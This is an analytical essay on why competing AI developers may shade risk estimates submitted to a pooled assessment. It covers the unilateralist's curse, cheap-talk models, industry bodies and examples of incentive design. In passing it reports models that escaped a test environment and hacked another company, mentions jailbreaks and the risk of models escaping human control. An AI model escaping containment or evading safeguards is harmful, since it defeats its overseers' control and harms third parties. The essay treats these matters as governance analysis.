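# Incentives to Misreport Risk When Competing AI Developers Pool Their Assessments

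## What a pooled risk assessment is and why it depends on honest reports

In a pooled risk assessment, several AI developers contribute risk estimates or evidence to one shared judgement about how dangerous a model is. A risk estimate here means a developer's probability that a given action, usually releasing a model, leads to a catastrophe. The shared judgement informs the decision to release the model now or hold it until later.

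The members of such a pool compete with one another. A developer that reports a high risk for its own model may delay its own product, and one that reports a high risk for a whole class of models may delay a rival's. Since its report can influence a decision that affects its earnings, a developer may report a risk estimate higher or lower than the one it holds, which is called shading.

### What goes into the pool and what comes out

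The least a developer can contribute is a single number, such as "two per cent", which is easy to combine with other developers' numbers but almost impossible for the other developers to check. A developer can also contribute a risk level, which is coarser than a number. Some developers' safety policies define levels of this kind, with stronger safeguards at each higher level.

Evidence is bulkier and more useful. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers of the most capable models could report to governments, outside experts and each other. The list includes the results of safety tests before and after deployment, incidents that caused serious harm, "near misses" that did not, signs of dangerous abilities such as deception or help with biological weapons, and descriptions of safeguards, including any failures. Details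 of training runs would go only to governments because they are commercially sensitive. Developers would receive information only if they contributed some. This gives a company a reason to join but not to report accurately, since a developer that submits a slanted report still receives everyone else's.

A pool's output depends on how much power its members give it. It may only provide information and leave each developer to decide alone, recommend further tests, or bind its members to a decision to release or hold back a model. Developers are more tempted to shade their reports when the pool has more power, because they gain nothing from a false report that doesn't affect any decision.

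Suppose five developers honestly estimate the risk of a new kind of model at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%, and they have agreed to release it only if the average is below 2.5%. The average is 3%, so they don't release it. If the developer whose estimate is 4% reports 1% instead, the average drops to 2.4% and the model is released. The other developers cannot tell the false report of 1% from the honest one.

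### Why pool at all

Without a pool, each of those five developers would decide for itself based on its own evidence. The one at 1% might well release, and the other four could not undo that by holding back.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, any of N agents can undertake an initiative whose true value to everyone is V\*. Each agent's estimate is V\* plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is positive. When V\* is negative, each agent mistakenly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), where F(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. The chance that at least one agent does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

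Suppose a harmful initiative has V\* = −1 and agents' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, making the harm about as large as a typical error. One agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. No agent in the model is selfish or biased. The damage comes from letting the agent with the highest estimate of value decide, and in a release decision that tends to be the developer with the lowest risk estimate.

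Pooling bases the decision on the middle of the group's estimates. If the five agents average their estimates, the errors largely cancel and the chance of wrongly going ahead falls to about 1%. With a majority vote, which in effect follows the median estimate, the chance is about 3%. Bostrom and colleagues point out that giving every member a veto produces the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic estimate then decides. A bias towards holding back may be worthwhile for catastrophic risks, but a veto also gives every member an easy way to stop a competitor.

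An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by requiring a higher estimate of an initiative's value before it acts. In one version of the model, where initiatives are worth zero on average, two agents do best by acting only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents by acting only on estimates above 1. An AI developer following this rule would hold back a model it believes worth releasing, because of a calculation about its rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why this is a lot to ask: when coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that spends less on safety gains ground, which gives its rivals a reason to spend less too. The paper adds that the advantage of moving first may turn out to be weak or absent in AI, which would ease the pressure.

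A reasonable objection to deferring to the group is that it would have silenced people such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his peers presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues accept that deference makes things worse when members of a group are already too reluctant to act alone. Companies racing to release AI systems seem unlikely to have that problem.

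### Three ways a report can be wrong

The 1% and 3% figures assume that every member reports what it believes and that the members' errors are independent and unbiased. The table below drops those assumptions one at a time for the same five developers and the same harmful release. Overstating the value of a release is the same here as understating its risk, and one unit is the size of a typical honest mistake.

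| How the five decide | Honest reports, independent errors | All five too optimistic by one unit | One developer overstates the value by five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 58% | 97% | about 100% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 50% | 12% |
| Average of the reports | 1% | 50% | 50% |

*Chance that a harmful release (V\* = −1) goes ahead.*

Honest error is the easiest of these to tolerate. Askell and colleagues warned that the safety of AI systems may be extremely difficult to measure even for people who understand the technical details, so developers will make mistakes in good faith. Averaging their reports reduces the effect of these mistakes if they are at least partly independent. But when developers all rely on the same test, they share its blind spots, which averaging does not remove. Fines for lying do not reduce honest error, but more testing and more sharing of raw results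 help.

Sincere optimism is harder to deal with. It comes partly from motivated reasoning, which is accepting evidence for a welcome conclusion more readily than evidence against it, and partly from who makes the assessments. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some agents cannot undertake an initiative only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means, so a vote among those who can is skewed towards enthusiasts. Likewise, people who think a technology too dangerous to build are less likely to take a job building it. This is reasoning rather than measurement, and the one-unit bias in the table is only an illustration.

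If all members share the optimism, neither the average nor the median removes it. Comparing the reports does not reveal it, because they agree. Penalizing false statements does not correct it either, because each developer believes what it reports. Correcting it requires something from outside the group: evidence that others can judge for themselves, members who do not work at a lab, or a record of past forecasts scored against what happened.

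Deliberate shading means that a developer believes one estimate and reports another. Averaging is a poor defence, because a member who knows that the pool will divide its exaggeration by five can exaggerate five times as much. The median limits how far one member can move the result, but not how far several can. Payments, audits or legal penalties can reduce shading by changing what the developer stands to gain, and so can requiring evidence instead of a bare number. Outsiders can't distinguish shading from optimism by looking at the reported number. If one developer's staff believe the risk is 1% and another's believe it is 4%, both developers can report 1%, and only internal records or testimony would show which one shaded its report.

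In economics, a *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns reports into a decision and, in some designs, into payments. It is *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting is each member's best choice under those rules. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to her can do no better than bid that amount, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. *Cheap talk* is a statement that anyone can make freely and nobody can check. A risk estimate sent to a pool with no other rules is cheap talk. The opposite of cheap talk is verifiable evidence, such as test results, logs or access to the model itself.

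### How far pooling had gone by December 2026

Developers had begun to pool evidence by then, but neither of the two main efforts is meant to collect probabilities of catastrophe or make joint decisions about releases.

The older one is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit founded in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to a legislative subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 all the member firms signed an agreement to share information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, narrow in scope and open only to members. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of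 concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged information of these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, under arrangements that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. They also planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. The Forum gives no figures for how much each member contributed, so outsiders cannot judge what members hold back. Jailbreaks are hard to misreport because the recipient can try them. A report that a firm's unreleased model has a dangerous ability is harder to check and would reveal more to competitors.

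The newer effort is a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body on 14 July 2026. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that he modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the leading labs to pay for the proposed body and independent technical experts to sit on its board. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

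Later that month, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By early December, they had not announced a launch.

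*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the plan. The authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into definite standards, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, which would overlap with the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. Membership was also unsettled. The planners did not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though a developer could come under the standards later if its model was capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry.

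Both open points affect honesty. A federal agency oversees FINRA, but none would oversee the planned authority, and the authority's founders have not said what it could do to a member that files a false report. Membership matters because the curse still applies to developers outside the pool. If three of the five developers in the earlier example average their estimates and the other two act alone, the harmful release still goes ahead about 32% of the time, compared with 58% when all five act alone and 1% when all five pool. Other arrangements bring in outsiders instead of pooling. One is a pilot by the evaluator METR with four companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported another, a voluntary pledge by six companies to hire external auditors by 31 December.

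### The steps in designing a pool

Anyone who designs a pool, or has to judge one, needs to work through the following:

1. Find out which way each developer is tempted to shade, since the direction differs with its place in the race and with whose model is up for release.
2. Work out how much an uncheckable estimate can still tell the other members, given those temptations.
3. Decide how far to rely on people's dislike of lying.
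4. Learn from LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that banks built from their own estimates and then manipulated.
5. Ask for checkable evidence in place of a probability wherever such evidence exists.
6. Pay for accuracy with scoring rules on questions whose answers will become known.
7. Compare developers' reports with one another where no answer will arrive in time.
8. Consider charging a developer when its report changes a release decision.
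9. Audit what developers disclose, and look for what they left out.
10. Set legal penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk.
11. Judge whether the combination is strong enough for a release decision to rest on it.

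## Working out which way each developer is tempted to shade its estimate

Before anyone files a report, a designer can work out which way each developer is tempted to shade its estimate. Let G be what the developer earns by releasing its model now minus what it earns by holding it, and L what it would lose in a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is p, releasing is worth G − pL more to the developer than holding. This difference is zero at p = G/L, the developer's indifference point. The developer wants to release at risks below this point and hold at risks above it.

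The next step is to compare each member's indifference point with the pool's threshold. A member whose point is above the threshold wants some releases the pool would refuse, so it is tempted to understate the risk. A member whose point is below the threshold is tempted to overstate it.

### Three developers and one model

Suppose developer A has a new model and two other developers, B and C, help assess it. The pool releases the model if the mean reported risk is 2% or lower.

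| Developer | Net gain from release | Own loss in a catastrophe | Indifference point | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9bn | $100bn | 9% | Release at any risk up to 9% |
| B | nothing | $100bn | 0% | Hold at any risk above zero |
| C | −$0.5bn (sales lost to A) | $50bn | below zero | Hold at any risk, even zero |

The public would lose a further $1,000bn. A disagrees with the pool only when A puts the risk between 2% and 9%. If A believed the risk was 12%, it would also want a hold and could report honestly. B is more cautious than the pool because it would share the losses from a catastrophe but not the profit. For simplicity, this example assumes that B always reports what it believes.

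The honest estimates are 3% from A, 2.5% from B and 1.5% from C. They average 2.33%, so the pool holds back the model. If A reports 2%, the mean falls to exactly 2% and the pool releases the model. If C responds by reporting 2.5%, the mean returns to 2.33% and the pool holds the model back. C then reports a higher risk than A, even though A's honest estimate is twice C's.

A could do this even if it took catastrophe seriously. At its own risk estimate of 3%, release is worth $6bn to A after subtracting its expected loss of $3bn. Release also has an expected cost of $3bn to B, $2bn to C and $30bn to the public, but A doesn't count these costs.

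A could then drop its estimate to 1% and C could raise its estimate to 3.5%, but A reaches its limit first because it can't report less than zero. Because the threshold for the average is low, any one developer can hold the model by reporting a risk above 6%, whatever the other two report.

The three developers together gain $8.5bn from release, and everyone together would lose $1,250bn in a catastrophe, so on these figures release breaks even at a risk of 0.68%. The 2% threshold is right only if customers gain about another $16.5bn from having the model on time. Without an estimate of customers' gain, a designer can't tell whether C's exaggeration made the decision better or worse.

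The loss in a catastrophe is the hardest input to estimate, and it can reverse the direction in which a developer is tempted to shade its estimate. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $65bn a year at its August 2026 pace, so $9bn is about seven weeks' revenue. Investors had valued the company at $965bn in May. If a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth that much, avoiding a $9bn delay justifies a risk of only 0.9%, and the company should be more cautious than the pool. If the company expected to lose just $20bn, perhaps because it doubted that courts could trace the harm to its model, avoiding the same delay would justify a risk of up to 45%.

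### How a different decision can reverse the temptation

In the example so far, a hold stops only A. Suppose instead that it binds every developer, and that $7bn of A's $9bn is business it would lose to rivals by waiting alone. Those customers would have no newer model to switch to, so waiting would cost A only $2bn. A's indifference point would drop to 2%, the same as the pool's threshold, and it would have no reason to shade its estimate. C's incentive may reverse. If C has a similar model ready that is worth $2bn to it, a joint release brings C a net $1.5bn, which puts its indifference point at 3% and tempts it to understate the risk.

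Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds the same effect in a formal model of labs racing through a period when AI increasingly speeds up AI research. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard, meaning the accumulated rate of catastrophe, before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab, the required reduction is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With three labs, this is about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, another 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. Under a rule that binds all three labs, the required reduction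 falls to 0.25%.

That is a 33-fold difference, but its direction is more dependable than its size, which depends on assumptions. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, and took a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from another group's scenario.

A developer may even leave catastrophe out of its calculations. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster hits every competitor, whoever causes it. The disaster therefore cancels out when each competitor compares moving first with waiting. Suppose a rival outside the pool is about to release a model with a 3% risk, and A's release would add half a percentage point. A then weighs a $9bn gain against an added expected loss of $0.5bn, although the total risk is well above the pool's threshold.

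*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a critical size, the firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. A developer in that position could sincerely fear the technology and still want to release its own model.

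A developer's position in the race also matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose shared risk depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when the danger is high, only pacing is. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader may pause until its rival or safety research catches up, while the follower can always race because its progress adds no risk until it takes the lead.

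In a pool, a laggard has reason to rate the leader's model as dangerous and its own as safe. The leader will understate the risk when a hold would stop only the leader. It may overstate the risk when the proposal is to freeze everyone, since that would preserve its lead. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how dangerous the technology is. If they had to learn it from each other, each might exaggerate the danger to persuade the other to pause. In their model, pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

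Theory is less clear about how many competitors are dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding firms increases both speed and the risk of doom. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier found that two rivals can be the worst case, because with more players a small loosening of safety is less likely to change who wins. The result depends largely on whether a new entrant reduces each firm's share of responsibility for the danger. In the main version of Gan's model it does, and the hurdle rises from 5% with two labs to 10.6% with four. When Gan fixes the hazard each lab creates, the contest's contribution peaks at three labs and then falls.

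In Polborn's other result, which is more useful to a designer, all players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who values winning most. This suggests that a pool's designer should first examine the member with the highest indifference point.

The direction of the bias changes again when members take turns judging each other's models. A and C each overstate the risk of the other's model and understate the risk of their own. Suppose three developers each have a model with a true risk of 2%, and each subtracts one percentage point for its own model and adds one for its rivals'. Every model then receives reports of 1%, 3% and 3%, which average 2.33%, so the pool holds back all three. If the pool had asked only the owners, it would have received a report of 1% for each model and released them all. Members who meet repeatedly might agree to judge one another's models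 leniently, in which case the rivals' reports would no longer offset the owner's.

### Reasons to expect understatement

The simplest motive for shading an estimate is to avoid delay, and it is stronger when a hold falls on only one company. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model days after its release on 9 June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic could not offer the model worldwide again until 1 July, according to *AISN #76*, which also covers limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Whatever prompted these restrictions, developers now know that the government may hold back one company's model while its rivals keep selling theirs.

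Investors add to the pressure to understate risk. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of "gambling with our lives", the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing. It replied that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That may well be true, but a company that may soon sell shares has a reason to say it even if it isn't.

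Political events that month added to the same pressure. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gan notes that the accord provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit or penalties, so in his model each lab gains as much from going faster as before.

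### Reasons to expect overstatement

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes the opposite motive. A firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its competitors more. Suppose a testing rule costs a large developer $0.2bn a year and drives out a small rival whose customers are worth $0.5bn. The large developer comes out $0.3bn ahead. The easiest way to get such a rule is to convince regulators that the technology is dangerous.

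In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic chiefly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he thought was harming startups.

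Anthropic's chief executive answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He cited SB 53, a Californian law that Anthropic had supported, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500m. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. Kahn recounts that when Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones.

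The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups. It has little bearing on rivals of Anthropic's own size, which are the companies Anthropic would share a pool with.

The evidence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes it hard to believe that AI companies invented the fear of AI to sell regulation. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. But someone who has sincerely worried about AI for a decade can still slightly inflate the risk estimate for a competitor's model.

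Alexander also mentions, and rejects, the theory that companies stress danger as advertising, because customers will infer that a system clever enough to threaten humanity can do office work. If developers have that motive, they have a reason to exaggerate what a model can do, as well as how well its safeguards work, since they want to release it. Collecting separate estimates of capabilities and safeguards would make both exaggerations easier to notice.

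### What the companies have done

Neither theory fits everything the companies have done. In early 2026 Anthropic removed a core safety commitment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. An article carried by the AI Now Institute placed the change in the context of growing competition and quoted Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The change fits the theory that races wear down caution. It fits the capture theory poorly, since a company trying to frighten regulators would be unlikely to relax its own rules in public. Separately, METR concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much its AI research was accelerating.

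OpenAI is the clearest counterexample. In August 2026 it disclosed that its then-unreleased model Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. Kahn reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. A company trying to understate its risks would not have volunteered that rating. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny, because in July other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

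Calls for a joint slowdown are harder to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and asked for the industry to have the option to slow down or pause. By September Amodei was arguing for "pacing the frontier", and the heads of other leading companies soon voiced support. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop seeking a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thought product liability already disciplined them.

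A company could believe its own warnings and still keep releasing models while asking for rules that bind everybody. In Gan's race model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may back industry-wide rules because shared limits relieve the pressure to cut safety. A scheming company could behave the same way, so support for rules that would burden a company more than its competitors is a more telling sign of sincerity.

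Based on this evidence, I expect developers to understate the risk of a model they are about to release, and to be less reluctant to report high risks for a rival's model or for the technology as a whole. The evidence is indirect because it concerns public commitments and lobbying, not probabilities submitted to a pool. A pool can also contain more than one kind of misreporting. Banks understated their LIBOR submissions to look financially healthy, and also moved them up or down to profit from trades.

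### Safety frameworks that refer to competitors

Some developers' safety policies give them another reason to overstate a rival's risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

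The wording varied a good deal. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would have to confirm the rival's position rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Microsoft and Amazon only compared a model's dangerous abilities with those of tools already available.

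Such clauses can let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. The reasoning behind them is that if terrorists can already get help from one unprotected model, protecting a second may achieve little. Williams and colleagues reply that a developer can easily overestimate a rival's capabilities or miss safeguards that the rival keeps confidential, and that competition encourages both mistakes. Even a correct comparison may not justify weaker protection, because misusers may not know which model is the least protected, and they may combine several. The argument is weaker still for loss of control, since two models that each carry a 1% chance of escaping human control together carry a chance of nearly 2%.

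In a pool, the clauses give a developer another reason to exaggerate a rival's risk. Suppose weaker safeguards would save C $0.3bn. If C exaggerates the danger of A's model and the pool holds the model back, C keeps the $0.5bn of sales it would have lost. If the pool releases the model anyway, C can cite the model's poor protection as grounds for relaxing its own safeguards, and saves $0.3bn. Without the clause, C would have gained nothing from an exaggeration that failed to stop the release. A wants its safeguards to look strong, partly so that its rivals have no excuse to save money on theirs, so it has one more reason to understate its own risk.

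OpenAI's conditions would make this harder to exploit, because a company has to share information supporting its claim and still keep stronger safeguards than its rival. But a pool's assessment, inflated by competitors' reports, could itself serve as the confirmation. A pool could forbid members to use its assessments to justify weaker safeguards. C would then gain nothing from exaggerating the risk if A released its model, though it would still gain if A held the model back.

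## How much an uncheckable estimate can tell the other developers

Once the members of a pool know which way a developer is tempted to bias its estimate, they can correct for it. They can't recover all of the developer's information, though, because the developer knows they are correcting. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information the estimate can still convey, and economists continue to start from their model when they study cheap talk.

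### One developer with a known bias

The model has two parties. The sender knows the risk and sends a message that nobody can check. The receiver then chooses an action, such as how strict an AI model's safeguards must be. The two prefer different actions, and both know how far apart their preferences are. The receiver makes no promises about how it will respond and does what looks best to it after hearing the message.

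Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest risk anyone considers plausible, not certain catastrophe. The receiver wants its action to equal the risk, and its loss is the square of the gap between them. The sender's loss works the same way, except that the sender has a bias of 0.1, meaning it always wants the receiver to act as if the risk were 0.1 lower than it is.

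This difference prevents the sender from credibly reporting an exact estimate. If the receiver believed every report, a sender whose estimate is 0.5 would report 0.4. A receiver who expects this adds 0.1 back, so the sender reports 0.3 instead, and they keep adjusting to each other until the receiver can learn nothing from the numbers.

Vaguer messages are more credible. Suppose the sender can only say "low", for risks from 0 to 0.7, or "high", for risks from 0.7 to 1. The receiver responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. A sender whose risk is exactly 0.7 wants an action of 0.6. Both actions are 0.25 away from that, so it is indifferent. A sender at 0.65 wants 0.55 and prefers to say "low". A sender at 0.75 wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it says "high". It would prefer to understate the risk slightly, but saying "low" would understate it too much.

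The boundary has to be at 0.7. If "low" covered risks only up to 0.5, the receiver would respond with 0.25 or 0.75, and a sender whose estimate was 0.55 would also say "low".

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the general condition for a sender who wants a higher action. Reversing it for a sender who wants a lower action, with a bias of b and j messages, the i-th range from the bottom has length 1/j + 2b(j + 1 − 2i). Each range is therefore 4b shorter than the one below it. The top range must have a positive length, which requires b < 1/(2j(j − 1)). The bias must be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. At a bias of 0.1, three messages are impossible because the top range would have a length of about −0.07.

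| Sender's bias | Most messages possible | What they cover | Cut in the receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | ranges shrinking from 0.26 to 0.02 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.53, 0.53–0.87, 0.87–1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.7, 0.7–1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–0.9, 0.9–1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | the whole scale | none |

The last column compares each case with hearing nothing, using a formula from *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that applies the Crawford–Sobel model to the honesty of language models. By that formula, the receiver's expected loss is the sum of the cubed lengths of the ranges, divided by 12. The sender's expected loss is the same amount plus b². At a bias of 0.1, the sender's expected loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if the receiver always knew the truth. A biased developer that has not yet learned the risk would therefore gain from a way to prove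 what it says, which gives it a reason to accept checks.

These are best cases. There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make its messages informative. Crawford and Sobel show, under further assumptions, that both parties would choose the equilibrium with the most messages if they had to choose before the sender learned the risk. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

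One of the two messages is more informative than the other. When a developer tempted to understate the risk reports "high", the other developers can narrow the risk to the top three-tenths of the scale, while "low" leaves the remaining seven-tenths possible. For a rival tempted to overstate the risk by 0.1, "low" is the more informative message and covers only 0 to 0.3. A pool should therefore give more weight to a report that goes against the reporter's interest.

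The sender can convey even less when the choice is between release and hold, because it can reveal only which of the two it prefers. Developer A in the earlier example would release at any risk up to 9%, so it could credibly tell the pool only whether the risk was above 9%. This would be little help to a pool with a 2% threshold, which needs to know whether the risk is above 2%.

Real biases may also vary with the risk. According to *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026), a paper on electricity use, a sender whose bias always points the same way can use only a finite number of messages, but the number is unlimited if the sender wants a lower action than the receiver at the bottom of the scale and a higher one at the top. A developer could fit that description if it were more eager than the pool to release fairly safe models and more worried about dangerous ones.

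An audience can make the bias worse. In an example from *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), adding a witness to a private conversation raises the sender's effective bias from δ to δ + δ². A bias of 0.08 would become 0.086, which would reduce the number of credible messages from three to two. The size of the effect depends on that model, but developers have reason to speak more freely if their reports won't reach investors.

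### Asking several developers

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies a receiver who consults two experts. Both know the truth, and they speak in turn. In one example, the experts are biased in the same direction, by 1/40 and 1/9. The receiver's expected loss is 0.0083 with the less biased expert alone and 0.0332 with the more biased one alone. If the receiver consults both and each knows about the other, the lowest expected loss when both influence the decision is 0.0247, about three times the loss with the less biased expert alone. The second expert's chance to disagree changes what the first is willing to say. On this analysis, two developers that both want a release tell the pool no more than the less biased one would alone.

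If both developers are tempted to understate the risk, the pool can collect sealed reports and act on the higher one. As long as one developer is honest, the other gains nothing by understating the risk and has no reason to overstate it. But if both understate it by the same amount, neither gains by correcting its own report. The rule also assumes that both know the exact risk. When their estimates contain ordinary errors, acting on the higher one favours holding, as a veto does.

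Experts who are biased in opposite directions are more useful. Suppose developer A wants the pool to act as if the risk were lower than it is, and its rival C wants the pool to act as if the risk were 0.1 higher than it is. A reports its estimate first. The pool follows that estimate unless C objects, and C may object only by reporting a risk at least 0.2 above A's.

If the risk is 0.5 and A says so, C would like an action of 0.6. Objecting would move the action from 0.5 to 0.7, which is just as far from 0.6, so C has nothing to gain. If A instead says 0.45, C can object with 0.65, which is closer to 0.6 than 0.45 is. A then gets an action of 0.65, when an honest report would have led to 0.5. This rule reveals the exact risk only below 0.8, because above that C would have to name a risk beyond the top of the scale.

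The method fails if both experts have biases of at least half the scale. Krishna and Morgan (2001) add that if the biases are smaller and run in opposite directions, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal everything the experts know.

The weak point for a pool is the 0.2 margin, because the pool must know C's bias to set the margin at twice that amount. If the pool thinks C's bias is 0.05 and sets the margin at 0.1, C can answer an honest report of 0.5 with 0.6 and get what it wants. If the pool thinks C's bias is 0.2 and sets the margin at 0.4, A can report 0.4 when the risk is 0.5 and C will not object. Developers' biases are not known to anything like this accuracy. As the Anthropic figures showed, a different guess about what a company would lose in a catastrophe can even reverse the direction of its estimated bias. C also hasn't seen most of A's tests, so it may object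 to an honest report because its own estimate is different.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows how to get truthful reports from experts with large biases when there is more than one thing to decide. Suppose the pool must set both the length of testing and the strength of security. A wants shorter testing but agrees with the pool on security, while C wants stricter security but agrees on testing. The pool can ask A about security and C about testing, and neither has a reason to lie about the question it gets. According to an earlier version of the paper, it is sufficient that losses are quadratic, the experts report simultaneously, and their ideal points are linearly independent, which here means that their biases don't lie along a single line.

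That last requirement is the hardest to meet. If A wants everything looser and C wants everything stricter in the same proportions, their biases are opposite but still lie on one line. That fairly describes a dispute over whether to release a model. The method also needs at least two senders who know about both questions. According to Levy and Razin's *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, extra dimensions don't make communication possible with one sender when the conflict is large, except in knife-edge cases.

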